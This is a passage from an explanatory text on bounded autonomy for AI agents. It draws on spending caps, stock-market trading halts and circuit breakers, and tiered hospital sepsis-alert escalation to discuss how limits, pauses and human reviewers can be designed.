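The main objection to bounded autonomy is that a limit tight enough to be safe may stop the agent when it is most needed. In the ransomware attack described earlier, at least 40 machines encrypted files. A defensive agent that could isolate only five machines a day would have had to leave at least 35 of them running.

The objection is right that such a limit costs money, and the overseer should estimate how much. Suppose a company considers raising the limit from 5 computers to 50. It expects a serious outbreak once every four years, in which isolating more machines would save $2 million, or an average of $500,000 a year. It also expects the agent to malfunction twice a year and wrongly cut off 45 more computers each time, at $3,000 apiece, for a total of $270,000 a year. The higher limit is worth having at that rate, but not if the agent malfunctions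 four times a year, because the yearly loss would then be $540,000.

The faster a company can stop an agent, the higher it can set the agent's spending limit for the same maximum loss. Suppose the company can afford to lose $10,000 and the agent can spend $500 a minute. If enforcement takes ten minutes, the agent could spend another $5,000 after reaching its limit, so the limit can be at most $5,000. Cutting the delay to one minute raises that to $9,500.

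Limits can also be stricter in the more dangerous direction. A trading program that has reached its cap could still place orders that reduce its position, just as an insulin system can usually cut a dose more freely than it can raise one. This works only if the designer knows which direction is safer. An action that looks cautious can still do harm, such as isolating a computer that runs the company's payroll.

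Some urgent cases will still exceed the limit, and a person then has to raise it. The warning should come early enough for that. Google Cloud sends alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of a cap. With a $5,000 cap, the 80% alert leaves 50 minutes if the agent spends $20 a minute but only five if it spends $200. It would be better to send the alert when

(cap − amount used) ÷ current rate = time the reviewer needs to answer.

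If the reviewer needs 30 minutes and the agent spends $20 a minute, the alert for a $5,000 cap should go out at $4,400. At $200 a minute, the agent reaches the cap in 25 minutes, so no alert can be early enough.

Raising a limit in a hurry has its own risks. If someone manually lifts a cap, Google Cloud does not enforce it again that month unless someone sets a higher amount. A team that lifts its cap for one busy afternoon could have no cap for three weeks afterward. Service can also take up to an hour to return to normal, which may be longer than the urgent action can wait.

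FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, criticises firms that lack proper procedures for changing limits during the day, including prior approval and a way to ensure that temporary increases end. An emergency increase in an agent's limit should likewise have a new maximum and an expiry time, after which the old limit returns automatically.

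## Pausing to buy time: what trading halts show

Knight Capital's accident came from a single program, so a cap on that program could have contained it. But when prices collapse across a whole market, every trader may be within their own limits. An exchange's computers can measure the fall, but they can't determine whether the cause is a mistake, a panic or bad news that justifies lower prices. They can still halt trading to give people time to find out.

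A trading halt gives people time to react without settling whether the price is right. When a price falls fast, programs can send sell orders within milliseconds, while someone willing to buy at the lower price may need minutes to check the news. Without a halt, the price can keep falling just because buyers haven't had time to act.

US markets have three main kinds of pause.

| Pause | What sets it off | How long it lasts | What stops |
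|---|---|---|---|
| Stop logic, as it worked in 2010 | Automatic sell orders are about to push the price too far | 5 seconds | One futures contract |
| Single-stock price bands | A share spends 15 seconds at the edge of its permitted range | 5 minutes | That share, on every exchange |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% in a day | 15 minutes | All shares and share options |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 index falls 20% in a day | Rest of the day | All shares and share options |

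### Five seconds in the futures market

The E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Many traders leave stop-loss orders there, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

In CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff of the US regulators of futures and shares explain how CME's stop logic breaks this chain:

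1. The exchange's software checks which stop-loss orders the latest price would set off.
2. It works out how far those orders would move the price.
3. If the price would leave a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points either way (about half a percent), the software stops trading in the contract.
4. For five seconds, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place.
5. Trading resumes.

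On 6 May 2010, prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. At about 2:32 p.m., an asset manager's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, and the market dropped by more than 5% within minutes. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. The stop logic then paused the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover after trading resumed.

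The big seller's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery did not come from the seller giving up. CME Group, which owns the exchange, believes the pause gave traders time to supply the missing orders. That is plausible, but buyers might have come back at such low prices anyway, and one episode isn't enough to tell. The market also stayed fragile. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting near those prices, according to FIA, a futures industry association.

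Individual shares had no such pause, and many kept falling. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* reports that trading firms' systems had paused automatically after the sudden price moves, and that firms that normally stand ready to buy feared a wider problem. About 14% of securities fell 10% or more below their 2:40 price. Some sold for a cent, in trades the exchanges later cancelled.

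The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some falling shares to attract buyers, but other exchanges traded the same shares at full speed. The regulators' staff recorded two opposing views of the slowdown's effect. Some people thought that sell orders had moved to exchanges with fewer buyers, which made the falls worse. Others thought that the slowdown had brought in buyers who absorbed part of the selling.

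The five-second pause gave trading programs time to respond, but a person could barely have read a headline in that time. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. CME now also stops overnight trading in S&P 500 futures for two minutes if they move more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

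### Five minutes for a single share

After 2010, the US exchanges agreed on a common pause for individual shares. An early version of their *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* sets out the steps. Suppose a share has a band of 5%:

1. The system averages the share's price over the past five minutes. If the average is $50, nobody may trade below $47.50 or above $52.50.
2. The band moves when the average has changed by at least 1%, but no more than once every 30 seconds.
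3. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to $47.50 and no buyer takes it at once, the share enters a "limit state". Trading may go on, but not below $47.50.
4. If buyers take all the offers at $47.50 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, the share leaves the limit state and gets a new band.
5. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which applies everywhere. Trading normally restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and looks for one price that matches as many as possible.

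The 15-second limit state prevents trading halts in trivial cases. If someone enters too low a price by mistake, other traders will probably buy the cheap shares within seconds, and trading doesn't have to pause.

A sell-off in Asia spread to New York on 24 August 2015 and severely tested the bands. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that follow an index and trade like shares. Those 1,058 halts occurred in 327 products, an average of more than three per product, while 80% of exchange-traded products had none.

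One fund, the PowerShares S&P 500 Low Volatility Portfolio, stopped trading five times in the first half-hour. After each of the first three restarts, it traded for only 15 seconds before the next halt. The limit state also lasts 15 seconds, so the fund had probably reopened at a price already at the edge of its band.

Many of the halts delayed the recovery. Prices generally hit bottom within minutes of the opening, and Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows. One reason may be that the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day. A $50 fund with a normal band of 10% could fall 20%, to $40, in one step just after the opening. After 9:45, it could climb only 10% at a time, to $44 and then $48.40, before it got back to $50. Each step could involve another five-minute halt.

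Restarting trading caused trouble too. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines* explains that NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed most of the funds, let the price in a reopening auction move only a limited distance from the last price. If the fair price was further away, the auction could leave many orders unfilled, and the fund was likely to hit its price band again. Some exchanges kept traders' orders during a halt, while others sent them back to the brokers. ICI represents the fund industry, which had an interest in blaming the exchanges' rules instead of the funds. But the exchanges seem to have accepted at least part of the criticism. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that they moved to harmonise their halts that year.

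Many NYSE shares opened late on the morning of August 24, 2015, and a fund is hard to price when the shares it owns aren't trading. A five-minute pause could therefore end before anyone knew what the fund was worth. Late openings can't fully explain the swings in fund prices, because a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy attribute the fund halts to a surge in trading combined with a pullback by the firms that normally supply orders.

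### Fifteen minutes for the whole market

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6% in one day the year before. The current version works like this:

1. Each morning, a central data system calculates the three trigger levels from the S&P 500's previous close.
2. From 9:30 a.m., it receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with those levels.
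3. If the index is down 7%, the system alerts the exchanges, which stop trading for 15 minutes.
4. The exchange that lists each share reopens it with an auction, and the other exchanges wait for that auction to finish.
5. If the fall reaches 13%, everyone stops for another 15 minutes. At 20%, the markets close for the day.

The halts at 7% and 13% can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

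An out-of-date index can delay a halt or prevent it. On 24 August 2015, futures and a large fund that follow the S&P 500 fell 7% or more, but the official index showed a fall of only 5.2%, so there was no market-wide halt. The index still used Friday's price for every share that had not yet opened on its home exchange, as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* explains. The same weakness delayed a halt by more than four minutes on 9 March 2020, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*.

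That was the first of four market-wide halts in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The table uses figures from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Trading stopped at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
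| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The group included representatives of the exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from six trading and investment firms. It concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped promptly, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as the opening auctions in January, so the halts did not seem to drive traders away. Prices also became steadier after trading resumed.

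The SEC made the halt rules permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). It agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and done no apparent harm, but it found the evidence on whether they calmed prices inconclusive. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, which left little earlier trading for comparison. Prices are also usually most erratic at the opening and settle down later, with or without a halt. Some shares became more volatile after the halts, though that doesn't show that the halts were the cause.

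Some markets stopped late. CME did not receive the automatic alert, so its staff halted futures by hand when they heard the news on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges also let through about 5,000 trades after they should have stopped, and had to cancel them.

On three of the four days, futures had already hit a 5% overnight limit before the shares opened, so their price was no longer a guide to how far the market might fall. CME has since widened that limit to 7%. It also restarts futures five minutes before shares reopen, which gives traders a price to go by.

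### Korea's repeated halts

On 6 November 2026, the Korea Exchange halted trading for 20 minutes, its tenth halt that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The main index, the KOSPI, had fallen more than 8% by 9:03 a.m.

The exchange also has a milder pause, called a sidecar, which stops program trading (automated orders) for five minutes but lets people keep trading. It applies when futures on the main index have been down at least 5% for a minute, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). A matching version applies to sharp rises.

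By 30 July, the exchange had used sidecars 43 times that year on its main market, compared with 26 during the financial crisis of 2008. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that shares often kept falling until a full halt stopped them. The same thing happened on 15 October on the smaller KOSDAQ market, which closed more than 7% down. The next day, the index regained about 5%, and the exchange used a sidecar to slow the rise, according to *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (The Korea Times, 2026).

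These counts don't show that sidecars fail, because a turbulent market sets off more of them whether or not they help. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. But a sidecar is most likely to help when program trading is driving the fall. Several of the 2026 sell-offs followed doubts about spending on AI, and pausing program trading for five minutes does little to settle those doubts.

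### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A halt might also cause some of the selling it is meant to prevent. Traders who fear that a halt will trap them may sell early, which brings the halt closer and gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The incentive depends on how costly it is to be trapped. Suppose that selling in a hurry means accepting a price 0.5% lower, while being caught in a halt would cost an investor 4% on average. Rushing pays if

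chance of a halt × 4% > 0.5%,

which means a chance above 12.5%. If the halt is so short that being caught in it costs only 1%, the chance has to be above 50%. So we'd expect a weak effect from a 15-minute halt and a stronger one from a halt that closes the market for the day.

The first market-wide halt in the US fits this pattern. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m., after the Dow Jones index had fallen about 4.5%. The next trigger was a fall of about 7%, which, that late in the day, would close the market until morning. Trading resumed at 3:06, and the index reached the second trigger 24 minutes later. Many in the industry believed that the small gap between the triggers and the prospect of an early close had added to the selling. In 1998, the exchanges raised the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%. They lowered them to the current levels after the crash of May 2010,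 when the index fell about 9% without setting off a halt.

In China, the other main example, a rule for market-wide halts took effect on 4 January 2016 and stopped trading the same day. A US advisory subcommittee later cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as the market approached its 7% trigger, and recommended raising the US trigger from 7% to 10%.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group rejected that advice. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching the 7% trigger, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% trigger. If triggers strongly attracted prices, the index would probably have hit both. This evidence is weak because it covers only a few days. Of the four halts, only the one on 18 March followed hours of trading, so only that one gave traders much time to rush to trade before it. No US market has come close enough to the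 20% trigger to test the halt that gives traders the strongest incentive to rush.

The World Federation of Exchanges studied the same four halts using detailed trading data. It reported that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents exchanges, which run these halts and have an interest in defending them, so independent researchers should check these results. Less favourably for the exchanges, the study also found that firms that supply orders were more reluctant to return after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share.

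Evidence from China is mixed. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, examined individual shares from 2000 to 2011, when most could rise or fall by no more than 10% a day. They estimated, trade by trade, that on days when a share hit its limit, further movement towards the limit became less likely as the price got closer, especially for falling shares. This doesn't contradict the account of the later market-wide halts, because under a price limit an owner can still sell at the limit price if a buyer appears, whereas a halt stops everyone from selling.

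Research is also divided on whether halts help in general, and Moise (2023) describes the earlier results as conflicting. The evidence seems to favour short halts and widely spaced triggers for limiting the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before an expected halt. An AI agent with a deadline might also hurry to act before an expected pause. Its designer could remove much of that incentive by not counting the pause against the deadline.

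### When a pause is useful

Stopping a stock market for 15 minutes does fairly little harm by itself. Companies keep operating, and the halt mainly hurts people who need to sell or reduce a risk at once. Many AI agents work in settings where pausing does more harm. A robotaxi that stops in traffic blocks the street, and a defensive agent that pauses during a ransomware attack lets the attack continue. For such agents, designers first have to find a holding action that is safe to keep up, such as parking the car or cutting off one suspicious connection.

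A pause also has to cover everything that could continue the same harm. Suppose a company has 50 purchasing agents, and a faulty price feed makes an expensive part look cheap. If only the agent that detects the fault stops, the other 49 keep buying. CME automatically pauses some linked products together. According to CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023), when a future pauses, options on it pause too, and they restart a few seconds after it. The company should likewise stop every agent that uses the feed, but not agents doing unrelated and possibly urgent work.

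The right length depends on who has to respond. Another program may need only five seconds. If a person has to answer, and replies take 10 minutes on average, the chance of an answer during the pause is, under the same assumptions as before:

| Length of pause | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 39% |
| 15 minutes | 78% |

An early warning can improve these odds without a longer pause. On each of the four days in March 2020, NYSE opened its conference call before the index had fallen 7%. If the company alerts its reviewer five minutes before a 15-minute pause begins, the chance that the reviewer answers before it ends rises to 86%.

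Someone also has to decide beforehand who may restart the agents and what happens to actions that pile up during the pause. Some approvals will be out of date by then, so the software should check them again. Restarting all 50 agents at once would be risky because the fault may still be there. The company could instead restart one agent with a low spending cap and check its first few purchases before restarting the rest.

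If the agents soon have to stop again, another pause of the same length will probably not be enough. US exchanges can use each of the 15-minute market-wide halts only once a day, but the single-stock rules allow trading in a fund to stop five times in half an hour. After two pauses within an hour, it would be sensible to keep the purchasing agents stopped until a person has found the cause.

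## Tiered escalation in hospitals: who answers the alert

A hospital can't pause an infection the way an exchange can halt trading, so the patient gets worse while staff decide what to do. The people able to decide are usually busy with other patients. Many hospitals now use software that monitors patients' records and raises an alert when a patient seems to be in danger. In some hospitals, the alert goes straight to the physician or nurse treating the patient. Others use tiered escalation, in which dedicated nurses check each alert first and contact the ward only about those that look serious.

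### Why sepsis treatment loses value by the hour

Sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection, affects at least 1.7 million American adults each year and kills about 270,000, according to official figures quoted in Cheney's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*. Antibiotics can stop the infection but can't repair organs that have already failed, so the same dose does less good when given later.

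Adams and colleagues (2022) studied patients at five hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins. Among those who received antibiotics within six hours, they estimated that each hour of delay was associated with about 8% higher odds of death. These increases compound, so if 10% of patients die when treated immediately, about 12.3% would die when treated three hours later.

The true effect could be larger or smaller. Physicians tend to treat the sickest patients first, which makes fast treatment look less useful than it is. But patients with confusing symptoms tend to get treatment late, and they may be more likely to die for reasons other than the delay.

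Early signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses. Treating everyone at the first sign would help some patients but would also treat people who do not have sepsis, so hospitals use the alert to ask someone to judge which patients have it.

### From the model to the order

A typical alert leads to treatment in these steps:

1. The software recalculates the patient's risk as new measurements and test results arrive.
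2. The risk passes a threshold, and an alert appears in the patient's electronic record or on somebody's phone.
3. A nurse or physician opens the alert.
4. That person reads the record or examines the patient.
5. If a nurse opened it, the nurse contacts a physician.
6. The physician decides and enters an order.
7. The pharmacy supplies the drug, and a nurse gives it.

An alert does little for the patient until someone responds to it. A better model can raise the alert sooner, but the extra time is lost if nobody opens it for two hours.

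Raising the alert sooner also makes more of the alerts false, because the signs are weaker. The Johns Hopkins system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), sent an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ trouble. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, this followed feedback from clinicians. Waiting presumably made the alerts more believable, but it used up some of the time in which treatment works best.

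### Johns Hopkins: alerts to the treating clinician

The five hospitals began introducing TREWS in 2018. Its alerts went to the clinicians treating the patient, who could record whether they thought the patient had sepsis. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, found that physicians and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts. Among patients with sepsis, use of the tool was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier.

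Adams and colleagues then looked at deaths. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before anyone had started antibiotics.

| | Clinician confirmed the alert within 3 hours | No confirmation within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,220 | 2,657 |
| Died in hospital | 14.6% | 19.2% |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 3.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The paper's abstract and results text differ slightly on this figure.

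Nobody assigned patients to fast or slow review at random, so the lower death rate in the fast group doesn't prove that fast review saved lives. Suppose 12% of patients with obvious sepsis die and 24% of those with confusing symptoms die, regardless of how fast the review is. Clinicians will confirm the obvious cases sooner. If confusing cases make up 22% of the fast group and 60% of the slow group, the death rates will be 14.6% and 19.2%, the same as in the table.

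The researchers adjusted for measurable differences, which shrank the gap from 4.6 points to 3.3, but they couldn't adjust for everything a clinician sees at the bedside. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts on septic patients with complex or unusual illnesses, which is direct evidence of this problem. A busy ward could produce the same gap, because its staff may be slow to confirm alerts and slow at everything else.

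For reasons like these, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) rated the study at serious risk of bias. Some of the system's developers and the university also stood to earn money from the company that licensed it. Fast review may well have helped, but the study can't show how much.

### What automatic treatment would cost

If the software had ordered treatment itself to avoid a dangerous wait for a clinician, most of the patients it treated would have been people whom a clinician didn't think had sepsis. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. Older alert rules did worse, with fewer than 20% of alerts correct at other hospitals.

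Suppose 15% of septic patients die if they wait for review, automatic treatment starts an hour sooner, and the 8% figure is entirely due to delay. The death rate among septic patients would then fall to about 14%. By this rough calculation, for every 275 alerts, automatic treatment would prevent one death and lead to about 170 unneeded treatments.

A single dose of antibiotics might pass this test, which requires that it kill fewer than one in 170 of the people who didn't need it. The full treatment is less likely to pass, because it includes large amounts of fluid that can be dangerous for a patient with a weak heart. Unneeded antibiotics also breed resistant bacteria, which harm other patients. And a patient who is actually bleeding internally could lose time if staff assume the treatment under way is the right one.

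The count of 62 is somewhat too high, because some patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed did have sepsis. Still, the numbers support splitting the decision, so that blood tests start at once under standing orders and a person decides about the rest.

### Alerts that nobody reads

Clinicians who find that most alerts are false may stop reading them. This is called alert fatigue, and it is the hospital version of approval fatigue. A widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, missed two-thirds of cases in practice and raised many false alarms. In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

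That is far below the 89% for TREWS, though the two figures measure slightly different things and the hospitals differed in other ways. The TREWS developers worked with nurses and physicians from the start, which probably helped.

The number of alerts matters as well as their accuracy. Taj and colleagues describe COMPOSER, a system in two emergency departments whose alerts were right only about 20% of the time. But each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. At that rate, a nurse gets about eight false alarms in six months and can still take each alert seriously, which would be much harder if all eight came in one shift.

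### Kaiser Permanente: nurses who screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider, avoids the problem in its Northern California hospitals by hiding the alerts from ward staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes its system, the Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, the monitor estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care in the next 12 hours. It covers all kinds of deterioration, including sepsis.

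If the risk reaches 8%, several people deal with the alert in turn:

1. A specially trained nurse working remotely reads the patient's record.
2. The remote nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse in the hospital. These nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients of their own.
3. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the patient's physician.
4. The physician can start a rescue plan, such as a move to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, which focuses on comfort and the patient's wishes.
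5. The remote nurse keeps following the patient and checks that staff meet the program's standards.

This chain has more people in it than the one at Johns Hopkins and would be too slow for a patient whose heart has stopped. But the warning comes early enough to allow for the extra people. If screening and assessment take an hour, 11 of the 12 hours are left.

At this threshold, the system produces just one new alert a day for every 35 patients, but as a result it catches only 49% of the patients who deteriorate. Ward staff still have to notice the others themselves.

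Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals, mostly one after another, between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers compared patients who reached the threshold at hospitals running the program with patients who reached it at hospitals that had not started yet.

| Outcome for patients who reached the threshold | Program running | Not yet running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 15,487 | 28,462 |
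| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Went to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay, among survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program. The researchers estimated that it avoided about 3 deaths for every 1,000 ward patients, including those who never set off an alert. They found no sign that the extra attention had come at the expense of other patients.

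This is stronger evidence than the TREWS comparison, because a patient's group depended on when the hospital started the program rather than on how quickly a clinician responded. However, Kaiser chose most hospitals' place in the start order for practical reasons, so the early ones may have been better prepared. Puzzlingly, the researchers found no clear differences in the treatments patients received. They couldn't see exactly what clinicians did after an alert or when, and they accept that a broader change in hospital culture could explain the results.

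### When an extra reviewer saves time

If alerts are frequent, adding a screener can speed up the response, because it can shorten the wait for the physician by more than the time the screening takes.

The earlier queue formula for a single reviewer shows how. Suppose a physician takes an average of 5 minutes to handle an alert, and a nurse takes 3 minutes to screen one and passes on 30% of them. The table gives the average time until the physician has dealt with an alert that the nurse would pass on.

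| Alerts per hour | Straight to the physician | Nurse first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 14 minutes |

Screening makes the wait longer at two alerts an hour but cuts it by more than half at ten. These figures assume a physician who does nothing but answer alerts. A physician who also has patients to see would fall behind much sooner.

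Screening also adds a chance of error. If the nurse wrongly dismisses 5% of the real cases, the physician never hears of them. A hospital can measure how often this happens by having physicians check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

Dedicated screeners also need enough alerts to keep them busy. At Kaiser, about 34 hospital stays a day reached the threshold across 19 hospitals. That is enough to occupy a small central team, but fewer than two a day per hospital, so a single hospital would be paying a nurse mostly to wait. Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals may be unable to copy the arrangement.

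The same reasoning applies to a company whose AI agents ask for approval. If requests are rare, they should go straight to the person who can decide. Once that person has a queue, it is worth paying for a first reviewer, ideally one who serves several teams.

Software can also help by improving the order of the queue. One health system used a language model to flag urgent patient messages so that nurses would read them first. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that nurses first read urgent messages about 9 minutes sooner during business hours and 21 minutes sooner at other times. Because the model only changed the order, its mistakes delayed messages but did not lose them.

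### An alert with no new responder

A trial at four children's emergency departments in Colorado tested sending alerts to clinicians without a dedicated person to respond to them. The departments switched on the alerts in random order (a stepped-wedge design), and each ran the software silently until its turn.

In *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, Scott, Sevick and colleagues (2025) found that with alerts, 39.0% of children received antibiotics and fluid within an hour of staff suspecting sepsis, compared with 38.9% without alerts. They also found no difference in how many children went into septic shock, though staff considered the alerts valuable and unobtrusive.

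With 1,331 visits, the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. Its results were consistent with the share treated on time falling to about 28%, rising to about 54%, or anything in between. The clock also started only when staff suspected sepsis, so the main measure would not have shown whether an alert made them suspect it sooner, although a benefit might have appeared as fewer cases of shock.

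Results from South Korea are more favourable. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) covers three hospitals that had no rapid-response team. They trained ward staff and added alerts to the electronic record, but hired nobody and didn't require any particular response to an alert. Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%.

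If alerts alone did this, many poorer hospitals could benefit. But the study mostly compared earlier patients with later ones, so any other improvement over those years would make the alerts look more effective. Staff did not respond significantly faster, which makes it harder to see how the alerts prevented deaths. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

A Canadian study shows that results can depend on the comparison used. Kosmidis and colleagues found that deaths outside palliative care fell by 26% after a hospital introduced alerts with a set response for high-risk patients. When they accounted for changes on wards without alerts, the estimated fall was 21%, but the data were consistent with anything from a 50% fall to a 24% rise.

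### Alerts joined to a response

At Stanford, an alert prompted the nurse and the physician to meet about the patient. Patients got this meeting only if their risk score reached a threshold. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, who should have been almost equally ill.

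Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely than those just below it to need a rapid-response call or intensive care, or to have a cardiac arrest. This is good evidence, but only for patients near the threshold, of whom there were 963. Hakimzada points out that deaths did not fall. Some of the improvement may also reflect fewer rapid-response calls rather than fewer patients getting worse, because a call brings extra staff to the bedside, and a nurse who has just met the physician may not need to make one.

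In earlier data, only about 20% of the patients the model flagged deteriorated within 6 to 18 hours, according to an interview with the researchers in Medical Xpress (2024). A short conversation does little harm if the alert is false, so a hospital can accept many more false alarms when the first response is a conversation rather than a drug.

A hospital in Cleveland alerted a pharmacist instead. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary care, either alone or with a flag in the record and a message to the department's pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 without. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for those in ordinary care alone.

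The alert group did not receive more antibiotics or fluid overall, so the hospital seems to have treated the right patients sooner. The difference in hospital deaths could still be due to chance, according to Hospital Healthcare.

In a randomised trial from 2017, also covered by Kosmidis and colleagues, software monitored intensive care patients for sepsis and telephoned the charge nurse, who runs the unit. The death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower than with the previous detector. The trial had only 142 patients, so the difference was about nine deaths. A larger trial would probably find a much smaller effect.

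### Is it the alert or the person?

Most of these studies tested an alert and a response together, so they can't separate the two. A few give some indication.

A trial in Thailand comes closest to testing the alert by itself. It compared alerts from machine learning with alerts from conventional rules. Taj and colleagues report that 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with the machine-learning alert, compared with 60.1% with the rule-based one. The median time was only 4 minutes shorter, at 46 minutes compared with 50. A better model seems to help somewhat where staff already respond quickly.

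*Introduction of an emergency medicine pharmacist led sepsis alert* describes an Australian emergency department that changed its response by involving a pharmacist early whenever staff raised a sepsis alert. The share of patients who had blood cultures within an hour rose from 52.5% to 85.6%. That is a much bigger change than in the Thai trial, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and the hospital had more room to improve.

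The COMPOSER study also suggests that the nurse's response to an alert affects how soon the patient is treated. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse who acknowledged the alert intended to notify the physician immediately. However, nurses probably chose to do that for the patients who looked sickest, who might have been treated faster anyway.

Having a dedicated responder does not guarantee better outcomes either. In a randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues (2014), alerts went to a rapid-response team. Patients went home sooner, but deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change.

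A person with time to respond probably matters at least as much as a better model, since an alert can't help a patient until somebody acts on it. But the evidence that either one saves lives is still weak. To measure their effects separately, a hospital system could randomly divide its wards into four groups, with an alert, a dedicated nurse, both, or neither. Nurses without alerts would make regular rounds to look for patients in trouble.

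Such a trial would need about 2,600 high-risk patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 17%, and more if it assigned whole wards rather than individual patients. The Cleveland trial had 598 patients in total, which helps explain why it measured the time to antibiotics.

### When the first person doesn't answer

Hospitals can send an alert to the treating clinician first, then to a dedicated nurse if the clinician doesn't reply. They can use the TREWS figures to help decide how long to wait before the nurse takes over.

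Clinicians evaluated 53% of alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. If replies came at a steady rate, an alert still unanswered after an hour would have a 78% chance of being answered in the next two. The actual chance was 43%. An hour without a reply therefore suggests that the clinician is busy or has missed the alert, and that waiting longer probably won't bring a timely answer.

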